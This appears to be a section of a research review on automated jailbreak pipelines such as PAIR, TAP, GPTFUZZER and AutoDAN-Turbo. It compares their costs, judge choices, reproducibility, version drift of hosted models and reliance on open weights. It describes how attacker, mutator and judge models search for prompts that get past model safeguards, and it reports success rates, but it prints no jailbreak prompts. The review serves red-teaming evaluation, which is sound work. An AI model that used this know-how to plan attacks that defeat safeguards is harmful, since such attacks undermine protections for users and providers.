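Running a pipeline takes fees for rented models, hardware for local ones, and time in both cases. Providers usually charge by the token, with a higher rate for output than for input, so the fees for one role come to:

fees = calls × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

An attacker's input grows during a conversation because the program resends the history at every step. If the instructions take s tokens and each step adds h, a conversation of K steps needs Ks + hK(K − 1)/2 input tokens, before any discount for repeated text. That is 3s + 3h for PAIR's three steps, and 10s + 45h for ten. A mutator's calls include no history, so they stay about the same size. The target's share of the cost depends largely on the length of its replies, which are also part of the judge's input. PAIR caps these replies at 150 tokens and AutoDAN-Turbo at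 4,096.

A local model has no fee per token but needs enough memory to hold its parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a common setting, Vicuna-13B takes about 26 GB and Mixtral about 94 GB. DeepSeek-V3.1 takes about 671 GB even at one byte per parameter. The server that Yu and colleagues used for GPTFUZZER had eight graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 GB each, and that total of 640 GB would not have been enough for DeepSeek-V3.1.

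Providers also limit how many calls a customer can make per minute, so running calls in parallel saves time only up to that limit. At a limit of 60 judge calls a minute, for example, judging PAIR's roughly 8,860 replies from Llama 2 would take about two and a half hours. Yu and colleagues often hit such limits with GPT-4 and warn that a provider may block a pipeline that queries its model too often.

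### The published costs of PAIR and TAP

Chao and colleagues report that PAIR took an average of 34 seconds and $0.026 to find a jailbreak, with Mixtral attacking Vicuna through public interfaces. The program used 366 MB of RAM and no local GPU, since its models ran on the providers' GPUs, which the fee covered. GCG took 1.8 hours and 72 GB of memory on an Nvidia A100.

The published average of $0.026 is close to a best case, because Vicuna was the easiest target to jailbreak, at 10 prompts per success. Counting prompts spent on failed requests, PAIR used about 22 prompts per success against Vicuna and about 2,200 against Llama 2. At the same price per prompt, a success against Llama 2 would cost $3 to $6, depending on whether the $0.026 average includes failures. The target's resistance can therefore affect the cost far more than the attacker's price does.

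For TAP, Mehrotra and colleagues give a cost of less than $3 per harmful request, with GPT-4 as the evaluator. That is up to 115 times PAIR's figure, but the two are not like for like:

- PAIR's figure is an average, while TAP's is an upper bound that holds for six different targets.
- PAIR's target was a rented open model. TAP's six targets were all hosted models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.
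- TAP used GPT-4 to check every variant and score every reply, whereas the revised version of PAIR used Llama Guard.
- TAP's figure is per request, whether or not the request succeeds. Chao and colleagues describe theirs as the cost of finding a successful jailbreak.

Price per query is a slightly better comparison. TAP averaged 116 queries per request against Claude 3 Opus, so it cost at most 2.6 cents per query, about ten times as much as PAIR. The hosted target and the GPT-4 evaluator could easily explain the difference. In the worst case, TAP sends 400 prompts to the target and calls the evaluator 800 times for one request, although it averaged fewer than 30 target queries on most models.

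Neither paper breaks down its cost by role. Mehrotra and colleagues ran their experiments on a machine with an A100, so the $3 probably leaves out the hardware for Vicuna, their attacker. They note that TAP needs no GPU if all its models are available through providers' APIs.

### Why a cheaper evaluator did not make TAP cheaper

Mehrotra and colleagues also tried cheaper evaluators. With GPT-4-Turbo as the target, and GPT-4 still giving the final verdict, the results were:

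| Evaluator during the search | Success rate | Average queries per request | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84% | 22.5 | 27 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4% | 4.4 | 110 |
| List of refusal phrases | 4% | 5.6 | 140 |
| Llama Guard | 26% | 78.7 | 303 |

The last column is the average number of queries divided by the success rate. It is only approximate for the two 4% results, which represent two successes each.

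With GPT-3.5-Turbo or the list of refusal phrases as evaluator, each request appeared to need few queries because these evaluators often misclassified a harmless reply as a jailbreak, which ended the search. Llama Guard did better but used many more queries. Part of its disadvantage came from having no filter for off-topic prompts, which the phrase list also lacked. With GPT-4 as evaluator and the filter turned off, TAP needed about 77 queries per success.

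A cheap evaluator can increase the total cost, especially if the target is expensive. Cost per request is a poor measure because a search costs very little if it stops early when the evaluator wrongly marks a failed attempt as a success.

### Worked example: judging 50,000 replies in GPTFUZZER

Yu and colleagues timed five judges on the same 1,540 replies, one reply after another. GPTFUZZER's larger experiments allowed 50,000 target queries, each with a reply to judge. At the same speeds, the judging would take:

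| Judge | 1,540 replies | 50,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | Under 1 second | Under 1 minute |
| RoBERTa, run locally | 37 seconds | 20 minutes |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 4 minutes 21 seconds | 2.4 hours |
| ChatGPT | 9 minutes 15 seconds | 5 hours |
| GPT-4 | 1 hour 27 minutes | 47 hours |

Parallel calls would shorten the 47 hours, but only as far as the rate limit allowed. The mutator adds much less to the total, because such a run calls it only once per hundred judge calls. This helps explain how one pipeline could economically combine a hosted mutator with a local judge.

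RoBERTa also required work that the timings leave out. Yu and colleagues labelled 7,700 replies by hand to train and test it, which would take about 21 hours at ten seconds per reply, probably an optimistic pace. A specialised judge is worth this effort if researchers use it for many runs, but less clearly so if they use it once.

### Worked example: the learning stage of AutoDAN-Turbo

AutoDAN-Turbo's learning stage allows up to 300,000 steps (400 requests × 5 rounds × 150 steps). Each step calls the attacker, the target and the scorer, so the stage can take up to 900,000 calls. A warm-up on 50 requests and a final test round on all 400, with the same limit of 150 steps per request, add at most 7,500 and 60,000 steps. The whole experiment can therefore take up to about 1.1 million calls, not counting the strategy summariser. The actual number was lower because the program moves on once a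 reply scores above 8.5, but Liu and colleagues do not report it.

AutoDAN-Turbo's learning makes its later searches shorter. In the test round, it needed 6.72 queries per successful request, averaged over eight targets, compared with 52.56 for PAIR and 51.70 for TAP. These averages exclude failed requests. Including them would raise the figures for PAIR and TAP more than AutoDAN-Turbo's, because PAIR and TAP failed more often.

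Compared with PAIR, the library saves about 46 target queries per success. If the warm-up and learning stages ran to their limits, it would take about 6,700 successes to save as many queries as those stages used. HarmBench has only 400 requests, so building a library reduces total queries mainly if researchers reuse it on other targets and requests, or if learning stops well before the limit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that loading several models and building the library take a lot of computing, and suggest loading an existing library instead.

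Dang and colleagues report that RainbowPlus took 1.45 hours and AutoDAN-Turbo took 13.50 hours. Fitting a full learning stage of 300,000 steps into 13.50 hours would leave 0.16 seconds per step, so the AutoDAN-Turbo run must have used fewer steps or done many of them in parallel. RainbowPlus's mutator has only 3 billion parameters, which probably made it faster, but its search also works differently, so the ninefold difference can't be attributed to model size alone.

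### A 2026 comparison of AttnGCG, GPTFuzzer and PAPILLON

Few papers compare the costs of several pipelines under the same conditions. In *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs* (2026), Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers ran AttnGCG, GPTFuzzer and PAPILLON on one server with a 96 GB GPU. They used 18 HarmBench requests, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target and Llama Guard 3 as the final scorer. AttnGCG is a variant of GCG that also uses the target's internal attention weights. The other two are fuzzing pipelines and used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the mutator.

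| | AttnGCG | GPTFuzzer | PAPILLON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests jailbroken | 1 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Running time | 6 h 26 min | 3 h 9 min | 5 h 47 min |
| Target queries | Not reported | 9,000 | 6,600 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo tokens | None | 988,160 | 3,788,181 |
| Fees | None | $0.47 | $2.70 |
| Fees per success | None | $0.03 | $0.68 |

The fees are only for GPT-3.5-Turbo, since everything else ran locally. AttnGCG had no fees but took the longest and used up to 41.61 GB of GPU memory.

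Martignago and colleagues attribute the difference in fees mainly to how the two fuzzing pipelines use their mutators. GPTFuzzer tries each template on all 18 requests, while PAPILLON writes each template for a single request. PAPILLON also used GPT-3.5-Turbo as its second judge, so some of its tokens went to judging. PAPILLON called the model 16,858 times, or about two and a half times per target query. GPTFuzzer made 1,709 calls, more than three times the 500 expected for 500 templates, and the paper does not explain the excess.

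The comparison of cost per success probably favors GPTFuzzer, because it had more chances to pass Llama Guard 3's check. Llama Guard 3 checked the replies that GPTFuzzer's own judge had accepted until it confirmed one, whereas PAPILLON submitted only its best attempt for each request.

PAPILLON's own judge also seems to have stopped some searches too early. PAPILLON sent 6,600 queries in total, but the 14 failed requests alone would have taken 7,000 if each had used its full limit of 500. PAPILLON's judge must therefore have counted at least one of them as a success when Llama Guard 3 did not.

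The ranking warrants caution because Martignago and colleagues ran each pipeline once, on one target, which may have been vulnerable to GPTFuzzer's handwritten starting templates. They caution that one more success or failure could change the ranking, but the success counts of 15, 4 and 1 are too far apart for that.

### Whether open weights are still cheaper

In the 2026 run, fees for a small hosted model averaged $0.48 per million tokens with GPTFuzzer and $0.71 with PAPILLON, which gives a rough idea of what such a model costs. The averages can differ because the two pipelines use different proportions of input and output tokens.

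At those rates, the 300 million tokens that Yu and colleagues used to develop GPTFUZZER would cost $140 to $210. PandaBench, a benchmark that runs many attacks and defences against dozens of models, took about 3 billion tokens, which would cost $1,400 to $2,100. But GPT-3.5-Turbo is old and weak by 2026 standards, and a leading hosted model would cost considerably more.

A local mutator would have saved very little. GPT-3.5-Turbo cost $0.15 per hour of running time with GPTFuzzer and $0.47 with PAPILLON, less than it usually costs to rent a data-centre GPU. But Martignago and colleagues already had a 96 GB GPU for the target. An 8-billion-parameter target takes about 16 GB, so the card had room for a small mutator at almost no extra cost, though sharing it would have slowed both models. Local models therefore make the most financial sense for researchers who already have spare hardware.

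Few academic groups can run large open models locally, so researchers often rent them by the token, as they do closed models. Chao and colleagues rented Mixtral and Vicuna, and Young apparently rented DeepSeek-V3.1 to replicate TEMPEST. For a rented open model to cost less than GPT-3.5-Turbo in the 2026 runs, its average price would have had to be below $0.48 to $0.71 per million tokens, assuming it needed the same number of tokens. A better model might cost less overall, even at a higher price per token, if it needed fewer attempts. Several companies can sell the same open model, so researchers can choose the cheapest or switch if one raises its prices.

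The savings are clearest for a small judge that runs locally. It runs once per reply, needs little memory and has no rate limit. In timings by Yu and colleagues, RoBERTa was about 140 times as fast as GPT-4. Newer hosted models may be faster, but a pipeline that sends tens of thousands of queries still has to stay within the provider's rate limits.

### Costs that authors gave as reasons

Several authors mention cost, which did not always lead them to the same kind of model. Cost was one reason GPTFUZZER and PathSeeker used hosted mutators, but Yu and colleagues rejected hosted judges partly because of their fees, response times and rate limits. Chao and colleagues used public interfaces partly to reduce costs.

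Cost is a plausible explanation for the small attacker in AutoDAN-Turbo, the small mutator in RainbowPlus and PAIR's change of judge from GPT-4 to Llama Guard, but none of the three papers gives it as a reason.

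## Version drift and reproducibility of hosted models

Someone who repeats a published jailbreak experiment and gets a different success rate has four possible explanations:

- Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs with identical settings can differ.
- The provider has changed a model, or the filters around it, without changing its name.
- The provider has withdrawn the snapshot, so the repeat has to use another model.
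- The original authors left out a setting, and the repeat uses a different value.

Downloading a model's weights protects against withdrawn snapshots and unannounced changes, but not against randomness or incomplete reporting. Each of these four problems is detected differently. Randomness shows up when researchers run the same experiment twice on the same day. A setting missing from a paper may appear in the paper's code. A withdrawn snapshot is usually obvious because requests to it fail. An unannounced change is the hardest to detect because researchers need stored results from before the change and an identical test afterwards.

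### TAP's rerun of PAIR

When Mehrotra and colleagues used PAIR as a baseline for TAP, their success rates for PAIR differed from the published ones. They suggest that randomness in the attacker, or changes in the target or evaluator over time, may be responsible, but they don't try to separate these explanations.

Their results contain a partial test, because two of the targets were open-weight models that no provider could have changed. Chao and colleagues had used the same 50 AdvBench requests and the same attacker, Vicuna-13B, with GPT-4 as judge:

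| Target | Weights | Original rate | Rate in TAP's rerun | Change in successful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | Open | 100% | 94% | −3 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Open | 10% | 0% | −5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Closed (hosted) | 60% | 56% | −2 |
| GPT-4 | Closed (hosted) | 62% | 60% | −1 |
| PaLM-2 | Closed (hosted) | 72% | 86% | +7 |

The rates for the two open-weight targets changed more than those for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Changes in the GPT-4 judge could explain that, but changes in the targets can't. The largest difference, 14 points for PaLM-2, is less than two standard errors with 50 requests, so chance could plausibly explain the difference in any one of the five rows.

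PAIR's average query count against GPT-4 appears to have changed much more, from 16.6 in the original results to 39.6 in the rerun, mostly because the two averages are defined differently. Chao and colleagues averaged over successful requests only, while Mehrotra and colleagues included the failures. In the rerun, PAIR failed on every Llama 2 request after 60 queries on average, which suggests a limit of 60. If each failed GPT-4 request in the original experiment also used 60 queries, the original average with failures included would be 0.62 × 16.6 + 0.38 × 60, or about 33.

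It is also somewhat unclear which hosted models the two teams compared. Mehrotra and colleagues name the June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The July 2024 revision of PAIR names snapshots from November 2023 and January 2024, but its AdvBench success rates had already appeared in October 2023, before either snapshot existed, so readers of the revision can't tell which snapshots produced the 60% and 62%.

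### How TAP handled an inconsistent judge

OpenAI's interface did not offer deterministic sampling when Mehrotra and colleagues ran their experiments, so their GPT-4 judge could give different verdicts on the same reply. In their transfer tests, which measure whether a prompt that jailbreaks one target also works on another, they therefore asked the judge ten times about each case and counted a success if any verdict was positive.

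Counting a reply as a success if any of ten judge verdicts is positive makes the result more stable but also more lenient. If the judge flags a reply with probability q, and its verdicts are independent, the chance of at least one positive verdict is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰. A reply that the judge flags 10% of the time would count as a success 65% of the time.

Monteuuis and colleagues tested the opposite extreme, a ten-out-of-ten rule. For a reply that the judge flags half the time, the chance of a recorded success is 99.9% under TAP's rule and 0.1% under theirs. Comparisons within either study are still fair, because the same rule applies to every method, but success rates can't be compared between the two studies.

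### GCG's weaker transfer

Mehrotra and colleagues found that GCG's prompts transferred to OpenAI's models less often than earlier publications had reported. Of 50 prompts that GCG had optimised on Vicuna, 4 worked on GPT-3.5 and none on GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo or GPT-4o, even though the judging rule was lenient. Mehrotra and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's continuous updates were responsible.

They also point out that GCG's prompts have no natural meaning, which may make them less likely to transfer. That could explain why GCG transferred worse than PAIR and TAP, but not why it transferred worse than before, because its earlier prompts had no natural meaning either.

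Results in the revised PAIR paper make OpenAI's model updates a less convincing explanation for the difference in GCG's transfer rates. Chao and colleagues found that 57% of the GCG prompts that succeeded on Vicuna also worked on the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5. Mehrotra and colleagues found a lower rate on the June 2023 snapshot. If OpenAI had made each new release more resistant to GCG, the later snapshot should have had the lower rate.

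It is still reasonable to suspect that OpenAI changed the June snapshot or the filters around it without announcing the change, but neither paper tests this. The two teams also used different requests and judges, and probably different GCG prompts.

### PAIR's four success rates against GPT-4 Turbo

Several published rates for PAIR appear to describe the same model, GPT-4 Turbo. Chao and colleagues and Mehrotra and colleagues published two of them, and researchers following the HarmBench protocol published two more, 33.0% and 31.6%.

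| Success rate | Snapshot | Requests | Attacker | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | January 2024 (0125) | JailbreakBench, 100 | Mixtral | Llama Guard |
| 44% | November 2023 (1106) | AdvBench subset, 50 | Vicuna-13B | GPT-4 |
| 33.0% | November 2023 (1106) | HarmBench | HarmBench protocol | HarmBench protocol |
| 31.6% | November 2023 (1106) | HarmBench | HarmBench protocol | HarmBench protocol |

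The 4-point difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance alone, because its standard error is about 9 points. It also combines at least four effects, because the requests, attacker and judge changed along with the snapshot. The rows therefore don't show that GPT-4 Turbo became slightly easier to jailbreak between November and January.

The small gap doesn't show that the snapshots were equally robust either. Using Mixtral, the better attacker in PAIR's own comparison, should raise the first rate, while using Llama Guard, which missed far more jailbreaks than GPT-4, should lower it. Even if both effects were large, they could mostly cancel, or a real change in the target could offset one of them.

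Rates for the November snapshot range from 31.6% to 44% across protocols, a wider gap than the one between the two snapshots. The two HarmBench rates are only 1.4 points apart. Researchers therefore can't estimate version drift from these four figures, even roughly.

A direct test would resend the same stored prompts to both snapshots, score all the replies with the same local judge, and compare the two new success rates. The January snapshot needs retesting because PAIR kept prompts that worked on it once, some of them by luck, so their success rate would probably fall on a second try even with that snapshot.

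### What withdrawn snapshots make impossible to repeat

If a provider withdraws a target model, researchers can no longer reproduce the results on that target. If it withdraws an attacker, mutator or in-loop judge, they can't repeat any search that used that model, even on open-weight targets.

| Pipeline | Hosted model | Role | Results that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, first version | GPT-4 | Judge | All |
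| PAIR, revision | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Claude models, Gemini Pro | Targets | Those on the withdrawn target |
| TAP | GPT-4 | Evaluator | All main results |
| GPTFUZZER | ChatGPT | Mutator | All searches |

OpenAI has withdrawn the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Anthropic has withdrawn Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 2.1. Outside researchers therefore can't reproduce TAP's 76% success rate against GPT-3.5, or the revised PAIR's 3% and 0% against the two Claude models.

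Omitting a model's version from a paper can also make an exact repeat impossible, even while the provider still offers the model. Yu and colleagues don't specify a snapshot for GPTFUZZER's mutator, and Mehrotra and colleagues list PaLM-2 without a version.

Five of the seven targets in Chao and colleagues' experiments were hosted, so their claim that the change to Llama Guard makes the experiments "completely reproducible" is too strong. They also say that using public interfaces ensures reproducibility. These interfaces let other researchers run the same experiment without special hardware, but only while the providers keep the models available.

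If a team publishes its prompts and the target's complete replies, others can check the reported successes with a better judge or human labellers even after the target is withdrawn. They can't check whether a different attacker would have done better, because that requires new replies from the target.

### How much results vary by chance

The randomness study by Monteuuis and colleagues shows how much rates can vary when the weights stay the same. They repeated each of their four attacks with five random seeds on open-weight targets. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices. They then varied one setting at a time:

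| Setting | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Judge's temperature in final scoring, from 0 to 1 | Fell by 15 to 54 points |
| Consecutive harmful verdicts required during the search, from 1 to 10 | Rose by 12 to 30 points |
| Attack's random seed | Varied by up to 20 points in most configurations, and by 50 in one |
| Target's temperature in final scoring, from 0 to 1 | Varied by up to 18 points, in no consistent direction |
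| Judge's temperature during the search | Varied by up to 8 points for PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, and by up to 30 for Best-of-N with the larger judge |

The largest effect was on Crescendo, whose success rate fell from 86% to 32% when the judge's temperature rose from 0 to 1 and a success required ten harmful verdicts. Monteuuis and colleagues describe this effect inconsistently, writing in their list of contributions that a higher judge temperature inflates the rate for a single verdict but reporting a fall in their detailed results. A fall makes sense under the ten-verdict rule, because a more random judge is more likely to break a run of harmful verdicts.

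In a sample of apparently ten requests, one changed outcome moves a run's rate by 10 points. In general, if a run covers n independent requests, the standard error of the difference between two runs is at most:

√(0.5 / n)

This gives about 22 points for 10 requests, 10 points for 50 and 7 points for 100. The figure is lower when most requests are very easy or nearly impossible, because their outcomes rarely change. PAIR reports both 88% and 93% for Mixtral attacking Vicuna on 100 requests without explaining the difference, but the 5-point gap is within this range.

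Monteuuis and colleagues found that most of these changes did not alter the ranking of the attacks. They conclude that researchers who only compare attacks within a study can often leave the seed and the target's temperature unreported. For absolute rates, they recommend averaging over at least three seeds. They also want researchers to report the judge's temperature and the number of verdicts required during the search and in the final scoring.

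### Hosted models at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero should make a model choose the most likely token every time. Monteuuis and colleagues tested this on the hosted models Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by sending 20 prompts ten times each. The prompts covered facts, mathematics, code, creative writing and reasoning. All were harmless, because sending jailbreak prompts would have breached the provider's terms.

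The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Haiku and 58.5% for Sonnet, with 200 replies each, so temperature zero evidently did not make either model fully deterministic. However, the experiment measured differences in wording, many of which would not change a judge's verdict.

Small differences in wording matter more in a pipeline such as PAIR, where one changed sentence in a reply can change the rest of the conversation. Chao and colleagues gave their GPT targets a fixed seed and a temperature of zero, but PAIR's attacker still samples at random, so those settings can't make the whole search repeatable.

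Monteuuis and colleagues used no hosted models in their main experiments because of providers' terms. They note that commercial systems often add undisclosed filters and moderation classifiers around a model. A provider could change these without changing the model, and a dated snapshot name might not reflect the change.

### Jailbreak Foundry's reproduction of 30 attacks

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, provide broader evidence on whether published rates can be reproduced. They built a system that turns a jailbreak paper into working code. One language model plans the implementation, another writes it and another checks it against the plan. This takes an average of 28 minutes per attack. They used the system to reproduce 30 attacks, 22 with help from the original code and 8 from the papers alone.

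They then tried to match each paper's requests, target, settings and judge. The reproduced rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but individual differences ranged from −16 to +20 points. Ignoring sign, the average difference was 5.7 points. Three of the listed differences don't match the rates beside them, and correcting those raises this average to 5.9.

The average is also close to zero partly because of how Fang and colleagues repaired the code. The system made another attempt to fix attacks that scored more than 10 points below their published rates, but not those that scored too high. The extra attempt reduced the average shortfall of six attacks from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Without it, the average across all 30 attacks would have been roughly −1.5.

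PAIR and TAP were fairly close to their published results. PAIR reached 64% against GPT-4, compared with 62% in the original paper and 60% in TAP's rerun. TAP reached 86% against GPT-4o, down from 94%, a difference that would be four requests in a set of 50. PAIR's three rates span more than two years and differ by at most 4 points, so a large change in the result seems unlikely. But a change in the target could have been offset by a change in the judge, and the three experiments may have used different snapshots under the name GPT-4.

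Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge where the original judge was unavailable or impractical, including for three attacks that people had originally judged. Those results show whether the published rate holds under a substitute judge, not whether the experiment repeats exactly.

### What papers leave out

Fang and colleagues also measured the effect of incomplete reporting. They implemented five attacks from the papers alone, then again with the authors' code available. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, while the papers had reported 77.0%.

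The code added about 5 points for two simple attacks but 48.6 for GTA, a complex attack that runs over several turns. Fang and colleagues attribute the improvement to details that papers often leave out, such as default values, prompt formatting and rules for retrying failed calls.

The 77.0% average falls between the two implementations, so having the code did not guarantee matching the published result. One reason is that Fang and colleagues chose the five attacks partly for their large gains over the published rates. Another is that the system sometimes improved an attack. SATA-MLM, for example, scored 20 points above its published rate, partly because the new version handled retries better. An improved version is useful for testing models, but it does not exactly reproduce the original attack.

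One attack, ISA, stayed 16 points below its published rate after the additional repair, though its core logic already matched the authors' code. Fang and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from differences in message formatting, default reply length and the behaviour of particular providers. The four causes are hard to separate after the fact because a missing default and a change at the provider can look the same.

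### Recording the configuration in ACEA

Newer platforms make models easier to replace, so recording the configuration matters more. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a platform where one program attacks a shared target model and another defends it. All model calls pass through one central service, and whoever runs the platform chooses the model for each role, so two ACEA scores can come from entirely different models.

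In one test by Shen and colleagues, a deliberately minimal defence received a perfect defence rate over 30 rounds even though it blocked nothing, because the target refused every attack by itself. They got the same result with a second target. If a provider updated such a target and made it more compliant, the defence's score would fall although the defence had not changed. ACEA therefore also reports how often the defence itself blocked or filtered something, which was zero in this case.

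ACEA records every round, including the attack, the defence's decision, the reply and the verdict. For tests of data leaks, it can also give the target model made-up secrets and check whether one appears in the reply. When this check settles the result, ACEA doesn't call a judge model, so randomness or an update in the judge can't change the verdict. The check doesn't work for most harmful requests, because a successful reply to them has no fixed wording.

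### Where open weights still leave differences

Open weights fix a model's parameters but not its system prompt. In the experiments by Chao and colleagues, Llama 2's default system prompt includes instructions to be safe and avoid harmful, illegal or unethical content, while Vicuna's requires only helpful, detailed and polite answers. Running the same Llama 2 weights with an empty system prompt tests the model without those safety instructions. "Default settings" can also mean different things at different times if a developer or software package changes the default, so papers need to publish the full text of the system prompt.

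The software that runs a model can also change results, because it converts the conversation into tokens, sets the maximum reply length and determines when generation stops. Monteuuis and colleagues observed that some models were not fully deterministic at temperature zero, and they list hardware as a possible source of variation that their method does not address. An exact repeat may therefore require the same weights, software and hardware.

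Open-weight models run by a hosting company, such as those in PAIR's experiments, carry some of the risks of closed models because the company can change the software, the numerical precision or the system prompt. Researchers can avoid these risks by running the weights themselves.

Open-weight models also need exact names. Monteuuis and colleagues list IBM's Granite-4.0-1B among their targets but call it Granite-3.2-1B in their discussion of limitations. Their appendix resolves the conflict by giving the model's full Hugging Face identifier.

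Preserved models also become less representative as new ones appear. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 reproduced attacks on ten targets with the same requests and GPT-4o as the judge. The average success rate was 78.8% against GPT-3.5-Turbo, 29.5% against GPT-5.1 and 9.1% against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. TAP never succeeded against GPT-5.1. Even a repeatable result on Vicuna or Llama 2 may therefore be a poor guide to how an attack performs on newer models, hosted or open.

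Older open-weight models are still useful as controls. If a pipeline's success rate on Llama 2 stays the same while its rate on a hosted target falls, the target or its filters probably changed. If both fall, the cause is more likely the attacker, the judge or the pipeline's own code.

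## How much of the published evidence depends on open weights

Open-weight models wrote the prompts in most of the pipelines discussed so far, while hosted models did much of the judging, especially in 2023. The table below has a row for every pipeline in which a language model writes or rewrites prompts and the original model for that job is known. It omits methods such as GCG and Best-of-N, which have no attacker model. PAIR has two rows because its revision changed both the attacker and the judge, and the replication of TEMPEST has its own row because Young replaced the attacker.

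"Locally trained" means the pipeline's authors trained the model themselves for the job. "Not coded" means the counts leave the role out, though the paper may still name a model for it.

| Pipeline | Year | Attacker or mutator | In-loop judge | Final scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFUZZER | 2023 | Hosted (ChatGPT) | Locally trained (RoBERTa) | Locally trained (RoBERTa) |
| PAIR, first version | 2023 | Open (Vicuna) | Hosted (GPT-4) | Hosted (GPT-4) |
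| AutoDAN | 2023 | Hosted (GPT-4) | Not coded | Hosted (an OpenAI model), refusal phrases |
| TAP | 2023 | Open (Vicuna) | Hosted (GPT-4) | Hosted (GPT-4) |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2024 | Open (Llama 2 70B) | Open (Llama 2 70B) | Mixed (GPT-4, Llama Guard) |
| Crescendo | 2024 | Hosted (GPT-4) | Not coded | Not coded |
| PAIR, revision | 2024 | Open (Mixtral) | Open (Llama Guard) | Open (Llama Guard) |
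| PathSeeker | 2024 | Hosted (GPT-4o-mini) | Hosted (GPT-4o-mini) | Hosted (GPT-4o-mini) |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 2024 | Open (Gemma or Llama 3) | Open (Gemma) | Open (HarmBench classifier), plus StrongREJECT |
| TURBOFUZZLLM | 2025 | Open (Mistral Large 2) | Not coded | Not coded |
| RainbowPlus | 2025 | Open (Qwen2.5-3B) | Not coded | Not coded |
| TEMPEST | 2025 | Hosted (GPT-4) | Not coded | Not coded |
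| TEMPEST replication | 2025 | Open (DeepSeek-V3.1) | Open (DeepSeek-V3.1) | Open (DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama Guard 3) |

The information in AutoDAN's row comes from other papers. Xu and colleagues list GPT-4 as its mutator, and Mazeika and colleagues describe how AutoDAN scored its results. Rainbow Teaming counts as open-weights here, although it may have used an unreleased version of Llama 2.

The share of coded roles that used only open-weight models was:

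| Role | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 5 of 7 |
| Mutator | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 6 |
| In-loop judge | 0 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 8 |
| Final scorer | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 9 |

Mutators and judges seem to have moved towards open weights after 2023, but one more paper could change any of these cells. Open-weight models wrote the prompts in 8 of 13 cases, or 6 of 11 without the two rows for pipelines that revise or repeat an earlier one. GPTFUZZER's judge could also count as open, since RoBERTa's original weights are downloadable.

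The table covers only eight well-known papers from 2022 to 2024, whereas Fang and colleagues cite a curated collection of 258 jailbreak papers from those years. Papers may become well known partly because others can rerun them easily, which would favour open models. Search pipelines are also not typical of jailbreak methods. Of the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues reproduced, 16 construct a prompt once and only 6 adapt it to the target's replies.

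### Used, needed or convenient

The counts show only that researchers used open weights, which a model's name is enough to establish. Showing that they needed open weights requires evidence that the method depends on access hosted models don't give, or that someone tried a suitable hosted model and it could not do the job.

Open weights are most clearly needed for the target model. HarmBench's main results cover 16 text-based methods and 29 targets, of which 8 are hosted. Half of the methods have no results for any hosted target. Most of these eight, like GCG, use the target's parameters to choose tokens, and one uses the probability that the target will produce a given text. A ninth method, the transfer version of GCG, has results for hosted targets but still relied on open weights, because Mazeika and colleagues optimised its prompts against two Llama 2 models and two Vicuna models.

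Some combinations are also missing for the largest open models, which leaves 388 published success rates. The eight methods account for 156 of these and the transfer version of GCG for another 29, so 48% of the results needed open weights for the attack. A fine-tuned Llama 2 model judged the replies to all requests except those on copyright, so all the other results used open weights at least for judging.

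None of the eight open-weight attackers and mutators in the first table meets this standard. PAIR succeeded on 72% of requests against PaLM-2 with Vicuna as the attacker and 58% with GPT-3.5, although Chao and colleagues claimed in 2023 that it needed an open attacker. The difference is seven of the 50 requests, which is a reason to prefer Vicuna but not evidence that PAIR requires it.

Panfilov and colleagues more plausibly needed open weights, because they fine-tuned 22 attacker models not to refuse. A provider would be unlikely to allow that on its own models.

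Calling open weights convenient requires evidence that a hosted model could do the same job, together with some gain in cost, control or repeatability. Four of the eight cases meet it:

- In the first version of PAIR, Vicuna gave more control over the output format than GPT-3.5 did.
- In the revision, Mixtral had the same advantage and also did better than GPT-3.5.
- In AutoDAN-Turbo, the hosted Gemini Pro did about as well as the best open attackers.
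- In the TEMPEST replication, an open model replaced a GPT-4 attacker that had already worked.

TAP, Rainbow Teaming, TURBOFUZZLLM and RainbowPlus all used open-weight models, but none of them reports trying a hosted model in the same role, so the evidence doesn't show that they depended on open weights.

Hosted models can also be more convenient. Chao and colleagues pointed out that researchers could run all of PAIR without a GPU if they used GPT-3.5 as the attacker. In 2023 this mattered to anyone who could not get paid API access to Vicuna.

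### Default models in benchmarks and toolkits

Many researchers run a pipeline through a benchmark or toolkit that already has an attacker or judge, so they never choose one themselves. HarmBench was an early example. Several of the methods it covers originally used hosted models, mostly as evaluators, and Mazeika and colleagues replaced these with Mixtral 8x7B. They wanted to cut the cost of a very large comparison and to compare how much computing each method used. They acknowledge that the replacement "can reduce their effectiveness".

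HarmBench's results give a rough idea of how much the published evidence depends on open weights. The benchmark includes TAP in two forms. In the ordinary form, an open evaluator guides a search against each target. In the transfer form, Mixtral writes prompts against GPT-4, GPT-4 judges the replies, and the finished prompts are then tried on every other target. Against the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo, the transferred prompts succeeded on 58.5% of requests and the direct search on 36.4%.

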